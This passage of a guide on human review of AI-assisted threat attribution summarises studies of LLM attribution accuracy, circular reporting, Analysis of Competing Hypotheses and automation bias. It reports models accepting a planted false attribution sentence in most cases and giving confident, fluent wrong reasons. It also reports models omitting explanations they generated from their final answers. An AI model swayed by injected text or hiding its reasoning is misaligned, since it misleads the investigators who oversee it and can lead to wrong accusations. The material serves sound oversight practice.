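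Anthropic suggests that intent now distinguishes state operations from others better than skill does. But investigators have to infer intent from what the attackers targeted and what they did with the stolen data. This evidence can mislead, because a spy may sell data and a criminal may steal military secrets for a buyer.

AI companies do gain some new evidence. The influence operators in Anthropic's report reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Such reuse can link accounts that share no server or payment card, unless one operator has passed the files to another.

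### How well models name the culprit

In *AURA*, Rani and Shukla (2025) present a system in which AI agents search 2,199 published threat reports, name the group most likely to be behind an operation and justify the choice. They tested it on 30 newer reports. GPT-4o first extracted the techniques, malware, technical indicators and dates from each report, and the system worked from that extract with web search turned off. When GPT-4o also made the final choice, the system's first answer was the right group in 63% of cases and the right country in 87%. When the system could name two candidates, it included the right group in 73% of cases and the right country in 93%.

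With only 30 reports, a score of 63% could reflect a true rate from about 46% to 78%. The scoring also counted an answer as correct if it appeared in any of three attempts. Because the right answers came from the published reports, the test measured how well the system agreed with security companies, which can be wrong.

The wrong answers came with convincing reasons. Given evidence from a report on the Russian group APT28, the system chose APT29, another Russian group. Its stated reason was that APT29 targets governments and embassies and uses phishing, which is true of many groups. In another case it chose the North Korean group Kimsuky over Lazarus because the attackers had imitated a South Korean email provider. Rani and Shukla consider it a strength that the right group came second both times. That helps a reviewer who sees both names, but a company that published the first one would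 have accused the wrong organisation. A model also graded the explanations and gave them an average of 8.9 out of 10 for fluency, but nobody scored whether the reasons were correct.

Newer models scored higher on some tasks. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and others on material from existing benchmarks and threat databases. The best model linked evidence to the right actor in 89% of cases and attributed campaigns correctly in 71%. The best score for detecting false flags was 0.68, where 1 means catching every false flag with no false alarms. These tasks differ from AURA's, so the gap between 63% and 89% does not show how much models have improved.

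Meng and colleagues sorted the failures into three types. In the first, a model treats a superficial association as evidence. One system attributed suspicious traffic to the malware QakBot because the indicators looked similar, but the attackers were using the infrastructure of a different malware family, IcedID. Attackers can exploit this weakness by reusing another group's addresses or files. In the second, the model fails to resolve contradictions between sources. A system given several reports on one incident linked it to two different groups. In the third, the model relies on familiar patterns when the threat is new, which is a particular problem if the culprit has no profile yet.

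A model may also take a name from the wrong part of a document. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) had models extract the groups, software flaws and attack techniques involved in each incident from 315 threat reports. On the test reports, the two cheaper models found at least 96% of the correct groups, but only about a third or less of the group names they returned were correct. Across all three categories, about 66% of the wrong answers were background mentions, such as a group mentioned only for comparison, and 1.2% had no support in the text. Other AI models assigned these labels, so the shares are approximate. Checking that a quotation exists would therefore catch very few of these errors, so a reviewer has to read the surrounding paragraph to see whether the report connects the group with the incident.

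Qian then added one false sentence to each of 45 reports, attributing the incident to a different organisation. One model accepted the planted name in 73% of cases and the other in 96%. In related tests with invented software flaws, the models were about as confident in the false item as in the true one, and they kept repeating it when asked again. Qian did not run these tests on the more expensive model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

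Confidence still helped somewhat in deciding what to read first. When Qian kept only the 30% of answers that a model repeated most consistently, the share of correct ones rose by at least 10 percentage points in every test group. But for hacking groups, 11 of the 13 answers at the very top of one ranking were wrong. A team that accepts the names with the highest confidence without checking them could therefore publish some of the worst mistakes.

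Models can also be confidently wrong about who wrote a text. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models had to match three short handwritten exam answers to a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. Guessing would get a third right. Grok 4.5 scored 35%, GPT-4o 25% and DeepSeek V4 23%, with average stated confidence between 73% and 88%. These three usually attributed the boy's formal, hedged answer to an adult. Claude Fable 5 scored 94% with an average stated confidence of only 67%, so stated confidence depended more on the model than on whether the answer was right.

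Lee chose the texts because they defied stereotypes, and three exam answers can't show how often models misjudge writers in general, let alone hackers. When Lee removed the list of candidates and asked for each writer's age, Claude Fable 5 placed the boy's age correctly in only 26% of attempts, and the three weakest models never did. This result still matters for attribution because a list of suspects lets a model succeed by elimination, and in real investigations the culprit may not be on the list.

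Analysts almost never identify an attacker by choosing from a multiple-choice list, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CyberThreat-Eval*, a benchmark based on the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts. A reviewer should therefore ask the AI for its candidates before suggesting any, and always allow "none of these" as an answer. These studies did not test the strongest models of late 2026 on attributing real operations, so current systems may make fewer errors than the studies found.

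### Circular reporting and the 27-to-1 mistake

An AI investigator can collect dozens of published reports in minutes, and several may name the same group. Those reports may seem to confirm one another when they all go back to a single original, a problem called circular reporting. Some operators create it deliberately. Anthropic found a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova using Claude to write stories that a network of outlets then echoed, so that each claim appeared to be independently confirmed.

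One source can also be counted as two by accident. A tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence, led Anthropic to an operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic then said the same organisations' reporting had independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Their reporting may well be independent of Anthropic's account data, but the tip and the confirmation should count as one source.

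Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of how much threat reports overlap, *The CTI Echo Chamber*. They used OpenAI's o3 model to extract facts from 13,308 reports published over two decades. For each pair of publishers that covered the same group, they compared the countries, industries, motives and techniques reported, dividing the number of items both had reported by the number at least one had reported. The overlap was lower than the paper's title suggests, averaging 1.3% across all publishers and 23.4% among the 30 most prolific, though a few pairs exceeded 75%.

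The low averages suggest that most publishers do not simply repeat one another. But Suarez-Roman and colleagues did not trace copying between publishers, so even the pairs with high overlap may have observed the same attacks separately. Low overlap also makes reports hard to confirm. More than half of the groups appeared only once in the reports on specific attacks and actors, so a reviewer has no second account to compare.

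Having several names for the same group adds to the confusion. APT29 is also called Cozy Bear, Midnight Blizzard and Nobelium, and Suarez-Roman and colleagues had to merge 205 such names into 49. They also found that o3 added facts that were not in the documents. It recorded a financial motive for one attack based on prior information about the attackers' ties to a criminal group, although the report gave no motive. An AI investigator that does this can bring an old attribution into a new case and present it as fresh evidence.

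Simple arithmetic shows how much double counting matters. Suppose the example team has narrowed the operator of the 11 fake news sites to group A or group B, with even odds. The AI reports three clues: a rented server, a distinctive turn of phrase and a pattern of working hours. Each is three times likelier if group A is responsible. If the clues are independent, the reviewer multiplies:

odds of A over B = 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1

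Odds of 27 to 1 are a probability of 27/28, or 96%, which counts as "almost certain" on the ICD 203 scale. Now suppose all three clues come from one security company's blog post, which two other sites have summarised. The reviewer then has one piece of evidence, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability is 75%, or "likely". The chance that the team is about to accuse the wrong group is 25% instead of about 4%.

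Clues can also overlap partly. If the second and third each multiply the odds by only 1.5 once the reviewer knows the first, the odds are 3 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 6.75 to 1, a probability of 87%. Nobody can measure these factors precisely in a real case. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes the reviewer ask what each clue adds to those already counted.

Even the calculation with independent clues allows only A or B as the culprit. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 10% chance that someone else is imitating A, and splits the remaining 90% evenly between A and B. An imitator would produce the same three clues as A, so the clues can't distinguish the two. Group A's probability is then 1,215/1,530, or 79%, which is back in the "likely" range even though the clues are independent.

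### Comparing company reports

The strength of the published wording should match the evidence at each level. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two sets of ChatGPT accounts that it banned. One produced posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Anthropic's wording varies more from case to case:

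| Operation | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre posts (OpenAI) | The accounts "likely originated in China" and the operators likely worked for a private company with provincial government clients | Which company, and whether a client ordered these posts |
| Tariff posts (OpenAI) | Likely from China, but OpenAI "could not establish the operators’ precise institutional affiliation" | Which organisation ran them |
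| Spying on Ukraine (Anthropic) | "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard" | How likely the match is |
| Central African radio (Anthropic) | "a Russian state-directed covert operation" | How sure Anthropic is that the state directed it |

OpenAI generally distinguishes between the levels. It found that an account in the tariff network had posted images that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but wrote that this was not enough to establish a connection. However, it does not say what percentage "likely" stands for, and it leaves the word out of the title, which is all that many readers will see. "PRC-linked" could mean that the operators live in China, that they have government clients or that officials gave the orders.

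"Consistent with" is weaker than it sounds, because evidence can be consistent with several groups at once. If Anthropic used the public reporting to reach its conclusion, agreement with that reporting adds nothing. In another case, Anthropic had "high confidence" that users had passed their work to Russian state media, but gave no likelihood. Under the US intelligence rules, each judgment would need both. For the operation against Ukraine, that might read: "The operators very likely belong to Midnight Blizzard. Our confidence is moderate, because the targets and methods match but another group could have copied the methods." (The ratings here are invented.)

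OpenAI also had an interest in its findings. It relies on data centres, and it connected the tariff accounts to others that had spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. It acknowledged that the posts exploited real public concerns and reached almost nobody. Still, a company that attributes criticism of its own industry to a foreign government can make honest critics look suspect. At least one reviewer from outside the company should review this kind of attribution.

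### The checks in order

The example team could divide the eight hours for a public attribution as follows:

1. Separate the levels (30 minutes). The reviewer writes one sentence each for the operator, the group and the state, and notes which of them the proposed publication needs.
2. Trace every clue to its origin (2 hours). Clues that come from the same report, tip or dataset count as one. If the AI cites a summary, the reviewer finds the original and reads the passage around the group's name.
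3. Test how distinctive each clue is (90 minutes). The reviewer looks for other groups with the same tool, host or habit, and gives no weight to sophistication alone.
4. Look for forgery (90 minutes). The reviewer asks which clues an outsider could have copied, then compares records that ought to agree, as Soumenkov did with the header and the program.
5. Try other culprits (90 minutes). These include a contractor, an imitator, the victim of a stolen account and a group that nobody has named. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which scores the evidence against several explanations, is one way to organise this step.
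6. Write the wording (1 hour). Each level gets its own likelihood and confidence, and the headline makes no stronger claim than the text.

The reviewer traces the clues early because the results often change the rest of the review. If three clues turn out to be one, they don't need to test the other two.

The reviewer should stop at the last level that the evidence supports and write "unknown" for the rest. The group should be marked "unknown" if all the evidence traces back to one source that nobody can check, if an outsider could have copied every clue, or if a second candidate fits about as well. The state should be marked "unknown" if the only evidence is that a government would benefit or that the operators live in its territory. The reviewer should also stop when the eight hours run out, but reaching that limit doesn't mean the check has succeeded.

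Stopping before naming a culprit has drawbacks. A government that never faces an accusation has less reason to hold back, and victims may need to know whether a spy or a thief has their data. The intelligence rules also warn analysts against avoiding difficult judgments. A reviewer can reduce these drawbacks by reporting a partial answer, such as "one operator, likely in Russia, group unknown", and by passing a tentative name privately to an agency that may hold other records. A private tip needs the same statement of likelihood and confidence.

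The company can also publish its technical evidence without naming anyone. In February 2018, Talos described the conflicting clues in Olympic Destroyer and declined to name a culprit. Researchers elsewhere later exposed the forged header and traced the domain.

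## Choosing structured techniques that improve judgment

The eight-hour check of an attribution includes 90 minutes for considering other possible culprits, and the shorter checks also need a way to weigh rival explanations. Intelligence agencies teach structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and less biased. The best-known one, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), has done poorly in most experiments. Correcting probabilities that don't add up to 100% and averaging several people's judgments are simpler and did better.

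### How ACH works

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed ACH to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. It has eight steps:

1. List all the plausible explanations.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a matrix with explanations as columns and evidence as rows, and rate how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (very inconsistent) to +2 (very consistent).
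4. Remove evidence that fits every explanation about equally well.
5. Add up only the negative ratings for each explanation. The one with the fewest contradictions ranks as most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few items.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine them.

Suppose 40 accounts use a company's model to write posts against a new airport runway. The example team considers three explanations: one operator is posing as 40 residents, members of a real residents' group are sharing a template, or a reseller is passing on requests from unrelated customers. In the matrix below, the percentage after each rating is the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true. All the numbers are invented.

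| Evidence | Covert operation | Real campaign | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the posts follow one template | +2 (90%) | +1 (50%) | −1 (30%) |
| Most accounts are under a month old | +2 (80%) | −1 (40%) | −1 (40%) |
| Most log in through a commercial VPN | +1 (60%) | −1 (30%) | +1 (60%) |
| Most are active only in office hours | +2 (80%) | −1 (40%) | −1 (40%) |
| The payment cards belong to members of the residents' group | −2 (2%) | +2 (80%) | −2 (2%) |
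| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−3** | **−5** |

The team keeps all five items because none fits all three explanations equally well. ACH ranks the covert operation as most likely because it has the fewest contradictions. A company that acted on this ranking would ban 40 residents for campaigning against a runway.

### Where counting contradictions goes wrong

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability in light of evidence. If the five items are independent, the reviewer multiplies each explanation's base rate by the five percentages in its column, then divides by the total for all the explanations:

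probability of an explanation = (its base rate × its five percentages) / (the sum of that product over all three explanations)

If the three explanations are equally likely at the start, the real campaign ends up with a probability of 72%, the covert operation 26% and the reseller 2%. The result differs from ACH's mainly because of the payment cards. That evidence is 40 times more likely under a real campaign than under a covert operation, while the other four items together favour a covert operation by only about 14 to 1. ACH rates the card evidence as −2, which three weak clues at −1 each can outweigh. It also ignores the +2 that the cards give the real campaign, because it adds up only the negative ratings.

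ACH also leaves out how common each explanation is, so its scores stay the same whatever the base rates. Suppose 60% of the similar clusters the team has checked were real campaigns, 30% were resellers and 10% were covert operations. Those base rates raise the probability of a real campaign to 93% and lower that of a covert operation to 6%. If 90% of past clusters had been covert operations and 8% real campaigns, the same evidence would make a covert operation 80% likely.

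Heuer counted only contradictions because he thought evidence can disprove a hypothesis but never prove it. This reasoning works for universal claims such as "this tool never makes a mistake", which one counterexample disproves. But the claim that one operator ran 40 accounts is about a single case, and one conflicting fact rarely rules out such a claim completely.

Some versions of ACH reduce the problem with evidence strength. One software tool weights each contradiction by the reliability and relevance of the evidence, so a "very inconsistent" rating can count for as much as −4. If the team rated the card records high on both and everything else medium, the real campaign would win with a score of −3 against −4. But the tool still doesn't account for base rates. Small differences in judgment can also reverse the ranking on the same facts. If a reviewer rates the two items at 40% as neutral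 rather than inconsistent, the real campaign scores −1 and wins.

### Experiments with ACH

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (technical report by Cheikes, Brown and colleagues; journal version by Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) describes an early experiment that gave ACH some support. Twenty-four professionals, half of whom had worked in intelligence analysis, received evidence in stages. Once they had formed a belief, they gave more weight to evidence that confirmed it. ACH reduced this bias, but only among people with no analysis experience. The experienced analysts showed less bias to begin with. The experiment is weak evidence either way, because the 24 people were divided among four conditions and some who worked without ACH already knew the technique.

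In a larger trial, 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation were randomly assigned to learn ACH either before or after doing a task. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined their written work. The task was to judge which of four tribes in an invented region a captured man belonged to. The analysts were given each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job, along with how common each was in every tribe. By Bayes' rule, he most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

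| What the analysts did | With ACH (25) | Without ACH (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 facts as relevant | 23 | 17 |
| Considered how well the facts told the tribes apart | 20 | 8 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on particular assumptions | 15 | 1 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 | 13 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 | 8 |

Analysts trained in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were more thorough in several ways but no more accurate. They were also much less likely to use the base rates. Their ratings of how useful each fact was matched an objective measure far better than the other group's, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.17. But ACH users who rated the facts well were hardly more accurate in their answers than those who rated them badly.

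The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. Either difference could be due to chance in a group of 50, so the trial doesn't establish that ACH does harm. The team's two papers on these 50 analysts count as one experiment.

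Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts relied solely on contradictions, as they had been taught to do, and 19 also counted supporting evidence. ACH arguably never had a fair test, but a company could hardly expect its reviewers to follow the steps more closely than these analysts, who had just had half a day of training and had the instructions in front of them.

The puzzle was also much simpler than a real case because every explanation was listed and every fact was reliable. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used less certain evidence, asking 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether six graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants rated with the same letter-and-number codes that Unit 42 uses. Participants first stated what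 probability each term or code meant to them, so the researchers could calculate what each person should have concluded from their own numbers.

ACH users did no better on any of the tests. In both groups, people's judgments of which explanation was likelier matched the result of applying Bayes' rule to their own estimates only 65% of the time. Both groups were also far too cautious. Bayes' rule gave probabilities that were on average 33 points away from 50–50, but people's answers, after correction for totals above 100%, were only 13 points away. Even when ACH users had said that an informant was no better than a coin toss, they still rated his claim as favouring one side, with about a third of the effect of a perfectly reliable claim. The volunteers were not analysts, and because the cases had no known right answer, the experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy.

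Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with Daniel Irwin, in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Given the three clues from one blog post, such a user would report odds of 27 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. A matrix with a separate row for each clue may encourage this mistake, so the reviewer should merge clues with a common origin before drawing the matrix.

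Other tests of ACH have been no more encouraging. Among 191 law students judging a criminal case, those who learned ACH were no better at seeking evidence that might clear the suspect than those who had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups already sought more evidence of innocence than of guilt. Reviewers of six experiments concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, and they advised agencies not to require it. Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, took part in several of the experiments, so more replications by other teams would be useful.

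The layout of the matrix may also matter. In a later experiment, 161 staff and students at a UK university judged the same evidence in one of three formats. Those who saw the explanations in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to rely only on confirming evidence than those who saw ACH's layout or plain text. Reading along a row may make it easier to weigh all the evidence on one explanation before moving to the next.

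The researchers also gave ACH-style matrices to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Two-thirds weighed the evidence both for and against a hypothesis, and nearly all of those changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only nine counted just the evidence against, as ACH prescribes, and three of them changed their answer. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the study doesn't support ignoring favourable evidence.

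### Correcting and averaging probabilities

The trial of 50 analysts also found a simple way to make probability estimates more accurate. If someone's probabilities for a complete set of rival explanations don't add up to 100%, software can divide each by the total. This cut the analysts' average error from 23 percentage points to 13. It requires no training and can be applied however the analyst reached the numbers.

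Averaging reduced the error further. After a similar correction, the average of all 50 analysts was off by only 9 points. Averaging just two or three people achieved most of that gain, and adding more people made no statistically detectable difference.

Suppose three reviewers separately judge the 40 accounts:

| Reviewer | Covert operation | Real campaign | Reseller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
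| Ana, as written | 75% | 45% | 30% | 150% |
| Ana, corrected | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Ben, as written | 25% | 75% | 25% | 125% |
| Ben, corrected | 20% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Chloe, as written | 20% | 75% | 5% | 100% |
| **Average after correction** | **30%** | **55%** | **15%** | **100%** |

Working alone, Ana would have told the company that a covert operation was most likely. The average favours a real campaign, as Bayes' rule does, but puts it at 55% when the evidence and base rates together support 93%. All three reviewers were too cautious, and averaging can't remove a mistake they all make. If all three had read the same misleading AI summary, their average could be just as wrong as any one of them.

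Part of the improvement in the trial came from the arithmetic of averaging. Averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much as averaging the analysts' answers did, because extreme guesses cancel out and the right answers in this puzzle were moderate. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the four tribes more accurate, which it didn't do for random numbers, so the analysts' answers did contain some useful information. Since all these figures come from one puzzle, the team shouldn't expect the same gains on its own cases.

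Training in probability can help too. Karvetski and Mandel cite an earlier study in which analysts gave probabilities for two explanations and then chose one. Across eight problems, only 53% of the analysts always chose the explanation they had rated more likely. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning with tree diagrams, 83% did. The diagrams show how many cases out of a given number fall into each group, much like the table of 100,000 screened accounts.

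### Assumptions checks, devil's advocates and imagined failure

Agencies also teach many techniques that have been tested less than ACH. In a key assumptions check, the analyst lists everything that must be true for the conclusion to hold and assesses how certain each item is. In devil's advocacy, someone argues against the favoured conclusion. Analysts can also imagine that their judgment has proved wrong and explain how that happened, an exercise often called a premortem.

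*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, RAND Corporation, 2017) found that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation. Its pilot study relied on interviews with analysts and a qualitative assessment of finished work. The results were favourable for analyses that used the techniques, but the intelligence agencies didn't fund a continuation. Favourable interviews are weak evidence that the techniques improve accuracy, since many people who use ACH also find it sensible.

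Coulthart reviewed research on 12 core techniques for his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, and found that conflict tends to improve analysis, which gives devil's advocacy some support. His experiment with 21 graduate students confirmed two of the review's other findings but not that one. In a 2017 article on the same techniques, he rated analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) effective and the evidence for it highly credible. Mandel and his colleagues rejected that rating because the studies behind it were small and seldom measured accuracy. Most of the larger experiments came later.

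Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock warned in a 2018 critique, which Dhami and colleagues cite, that structured techniques can make analysts' judgments less consistent and that correcting one bias can create the opposite one. A devil's advocate may help an overconfident analyst but make a cautious one more timid. The participants in the graffiti experiment were already too cautious, so an exercise that only added doubt would have made their estimates worse. The person leading a premortem should therefore ask what would strengthen the finding as well as what would overturn it.

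Some indirect evidence supports imagining failure. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, who asked people how they would have responded if the evidence had pointed the other way. That question made them less likely to dismiss evidence against their own view. For account 4417, a reviewer can ask whether the team would have trusted the login history if it had suggested that the owner was guilty. This takes only a minute, but no study has measured how many wrong bans it would prevent.

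There appears to be no comparable experiment on key assumptions checks. The best argument for them comes from cases such as the hacktivist's stolen API keys, because writing an assumption down helps a reviewer who then looks for a record that tests it, though not one who skips that step.

### Making reasoning open to inspection

Defenders of the techniques cite benefits beyond accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that "the value lies in what they make visible". A commander who can see the assumptions and rejected explanations behind an estimate can judge how much to rely on it. The same is true of a manager who has to approve a ban, or a customer's lawyer who later asks why the company imposed it.

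This is a good reason to write the reasoning down, but a matrix doesn't necessarily show how someone reached a conclusion. In the UK trial, the final answers of 9 of the 25 ACH users contradicted their own matrices, and only one of the 25 applied the rating scale consistently. A manager who read only the matrices would have misunderstood how those nine analysts decided, but comparing each matrix with the analyst's conclusion would have revealed the contradiction. It would have been harder to see in a paragraph of prose.

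ACH may also help analysts think of new explanations, which the trial couldn't measure because the analysts received a list of all four tribes. Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with an easy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a hard one. That is convincing for weighing evidence but less so for thinking of explanations, which is often the hard part of an investigation. So the example team should keep the list of rival explanations, even though it has no good reason to use ACH's scores.

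### When an AI fills in the matrix

An AI investigator can draw up a matrix for each finding in seconds, so the time it takes is no longer the main objection. But a finished matrix, like an AI's prose, doesn't mean that anyone has thought about each item. The 15 ratings for the runway accounts may also look more objective than a paragraph of opinion, even though each is a judgment that could be wrong.

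Giving models structured techniques has had mixed results. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases, including computer outages, industrial accidents and company finances. The researchers removed the conclusions from expert documents and asked each model to suggest explanations or predictions worth investigating, with evidence for each. Each model worked once directly and once with a library of 12 techniques, including ACH, brainstorming and putting events in order. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into ratings like those used in chess.

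Nine models improved with the techniques and six got worse. The changes ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6. By comparison, about 360 points separated the best and worst models without the techniques. A model's starting score did not predict whether it would improve. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 75 to 129 points in the three scientific fields but only 9 to 18 in finance, computer operations and accident investigation, which are closer to threat investigation.

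Zhong and colleagues identify one possible cause of the losses. Some models generated several plausible explanations in their intermediate notes but left most of them out of the final answer. A reviewer who saw only that answer wouldn't know that the notes had included, for example, a stolen key. The example team can guard against this by having the system save every explanation it generates, along with the reason for dropping any of them.

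The judging model rated how good the answers seemed, not whether the explanations turned out to be true. Human experts largely agreed with its overall ranking of models, but they too were judging quality. Newer models may also respond differently to the techniques. It therefore makes sense for a team to test its own model with and without a technique, on cases where the team knows the answer, before adding the technique to every investigation.

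*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the person in charge of the matrix. A language model searches a set of documents and rates whether each item supports or attacks two or more rival claims. The system puts the evidence that best separates the claims at the top. People can open the source, change a rating or set an item aside, and the system then marks any earlier AI summary as out of date. The model can suggest additions to the user's argument, but none takes effect until a person accepts it.

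In one demonstration, the researchers compared the claims that the United States could and could not close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The matrix contained plenty of evidence, but most of it fitted both claims. This was more useful than a result favoring one claim, because it showed that the analyst needed evidence on how fast new factories could be built. In a legal example, setting aside one official report removed half of the support for a claim. A reviewer could likewise set aside the evidence from a single security company to see how much an attribution depends on it.

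Vink and colleagues showed the system to four experts in consulting, product development, law and immunology, in guided sessions of about an hour. They did not compare it with any other way of working, so the study can't show that people reached better conclusions. The experts pointed out that knowing whether evidence supports a claim doesn't settle how much weight that evidence deserves. A lawyer gives more weight to a supreme court's ruling than to a lower court's, and an immunologist discounts papers that haven't been peer reviewed. Vink and colleagues also warn that "an explicit argument is not necessarily a correct one".

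AI could also make it practical to replace ACH's scores with probabilities. The AI would estimate how likely each item of evidence is under each explanation, and ordinary software would apply the base rates and do the multiplication. The reviewer could then see that the runway case depends on the card records and open those first. But nobody has shown that a model's estimates are accurate enough to justify a ban, and multiplying poor estimates can produce a very high probability for the wrong explanation. The team should therefore use the result only to decide which records to read.

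### Techniques for each review tier

A person who took one minute over each rating in the runway matrix would need 15 minutes, which is longer than the whole check for a single-account ban. The example team should therefore use the cheapest exercise for most findings and save separate estimates for decisions that are hard to undo. All the times below fit within the existing checks:

| Check | Technique | Reviewer time |
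|---|---|---|
| Single-account ban or internal lead (12 minutes) | Imagine that the verdict is wrong, name the likeliest reason and open the record that would reveal it | 2 minutes |
| Referral or network ban (90 minutes) | List the assumptions and test the weakest (10 minutes), then have two people estimate probabilities separately (15 minutes each) | 40 minutes |
| Public attribution (8 hours) | List the assumptions and test the weakest (15 minutes), then have three people estimate probabilities separately (25 minutes each) | 90 minutes |

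These times are proposals, and no experiment has tested this combination. The short check uses the two minutes already set aside for finding an innocent explanation. For referrals, the second person's 15 minutes leave the main reviewer less time to read records, but that seems a fair exchange because the second person produced a clear gain in the UK trial. For attributions, the exercise uses all the time reserved for considering other possible culprits.

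For the two longer checks, the AI can prepare a table that lists each explanation in its own row, with the evidence for and against it but no scores. One row should read "something else", so that the probabilities can still add up to 100%. If the team has a base rate from its own past cases, it should print it at the top, because ACH users in the trial rarely used base rates even when they had them. Each person writes down a probability for every row before seeing anyone else's, and software then adjusts each person's numbers to total 100% and averages them.

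The reviewers should look at the separate estimates as well as the average. If one reviewer puts the probability of a covert operation at 90% and another at 10%, the average of 50% matches neither view, and the gap probably means they read some record differently. They should identify that record and read it together before anyone approves the finding.

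## Arranging the review so that the AI's answer does not settle it

The example team hides each reviewer's estimate from the others, but the reviewers may all have already read the AI's verdict. In experiments, even trained professionals made many more mistakes when they were shown a wrong AI answer. The size of the effect seems to depend on what reviewers see and in what order, and a team can change both without hiring anyone.

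### Experiments with wrong AI advice

A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using and questioning AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians then scored each doctor's reasoning without knowing which group the doctor was in.

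Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average and those given faulty ones 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, though the researchers planted errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, each planted error lowered the score on its case by about 28 points.

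The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from doctors losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. A doctor who missed the diagnosis after a faulty recommendation might also have missed it alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A reviewer who has just approved ten sound findings in a row may be in a similar position when the eleventh is wrong.

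In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had people answer before they saw any advice. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Most of the time, participants then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer, which they did in 23% of these cases.

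That figure includes changes after good advice as well as bad, so it doesn't measure automation bias. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in untimed practice, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. People who did badly in practice changed their answers more often. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with some, and 16% among those with the most. Slight familiarity with AI may therefore make a reviewer more willing to follow it.

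Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and looked separately at wrong AI advice. On the easier questions, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. These rates appear to include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so could not switch to it. Bad advice therefore probably overturned a higher share of correct answers.

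Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, although the analysis adjusted for this. Both groups followed wrong advice far less often than the radiologists did. Answering first may be one reason, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to show this.

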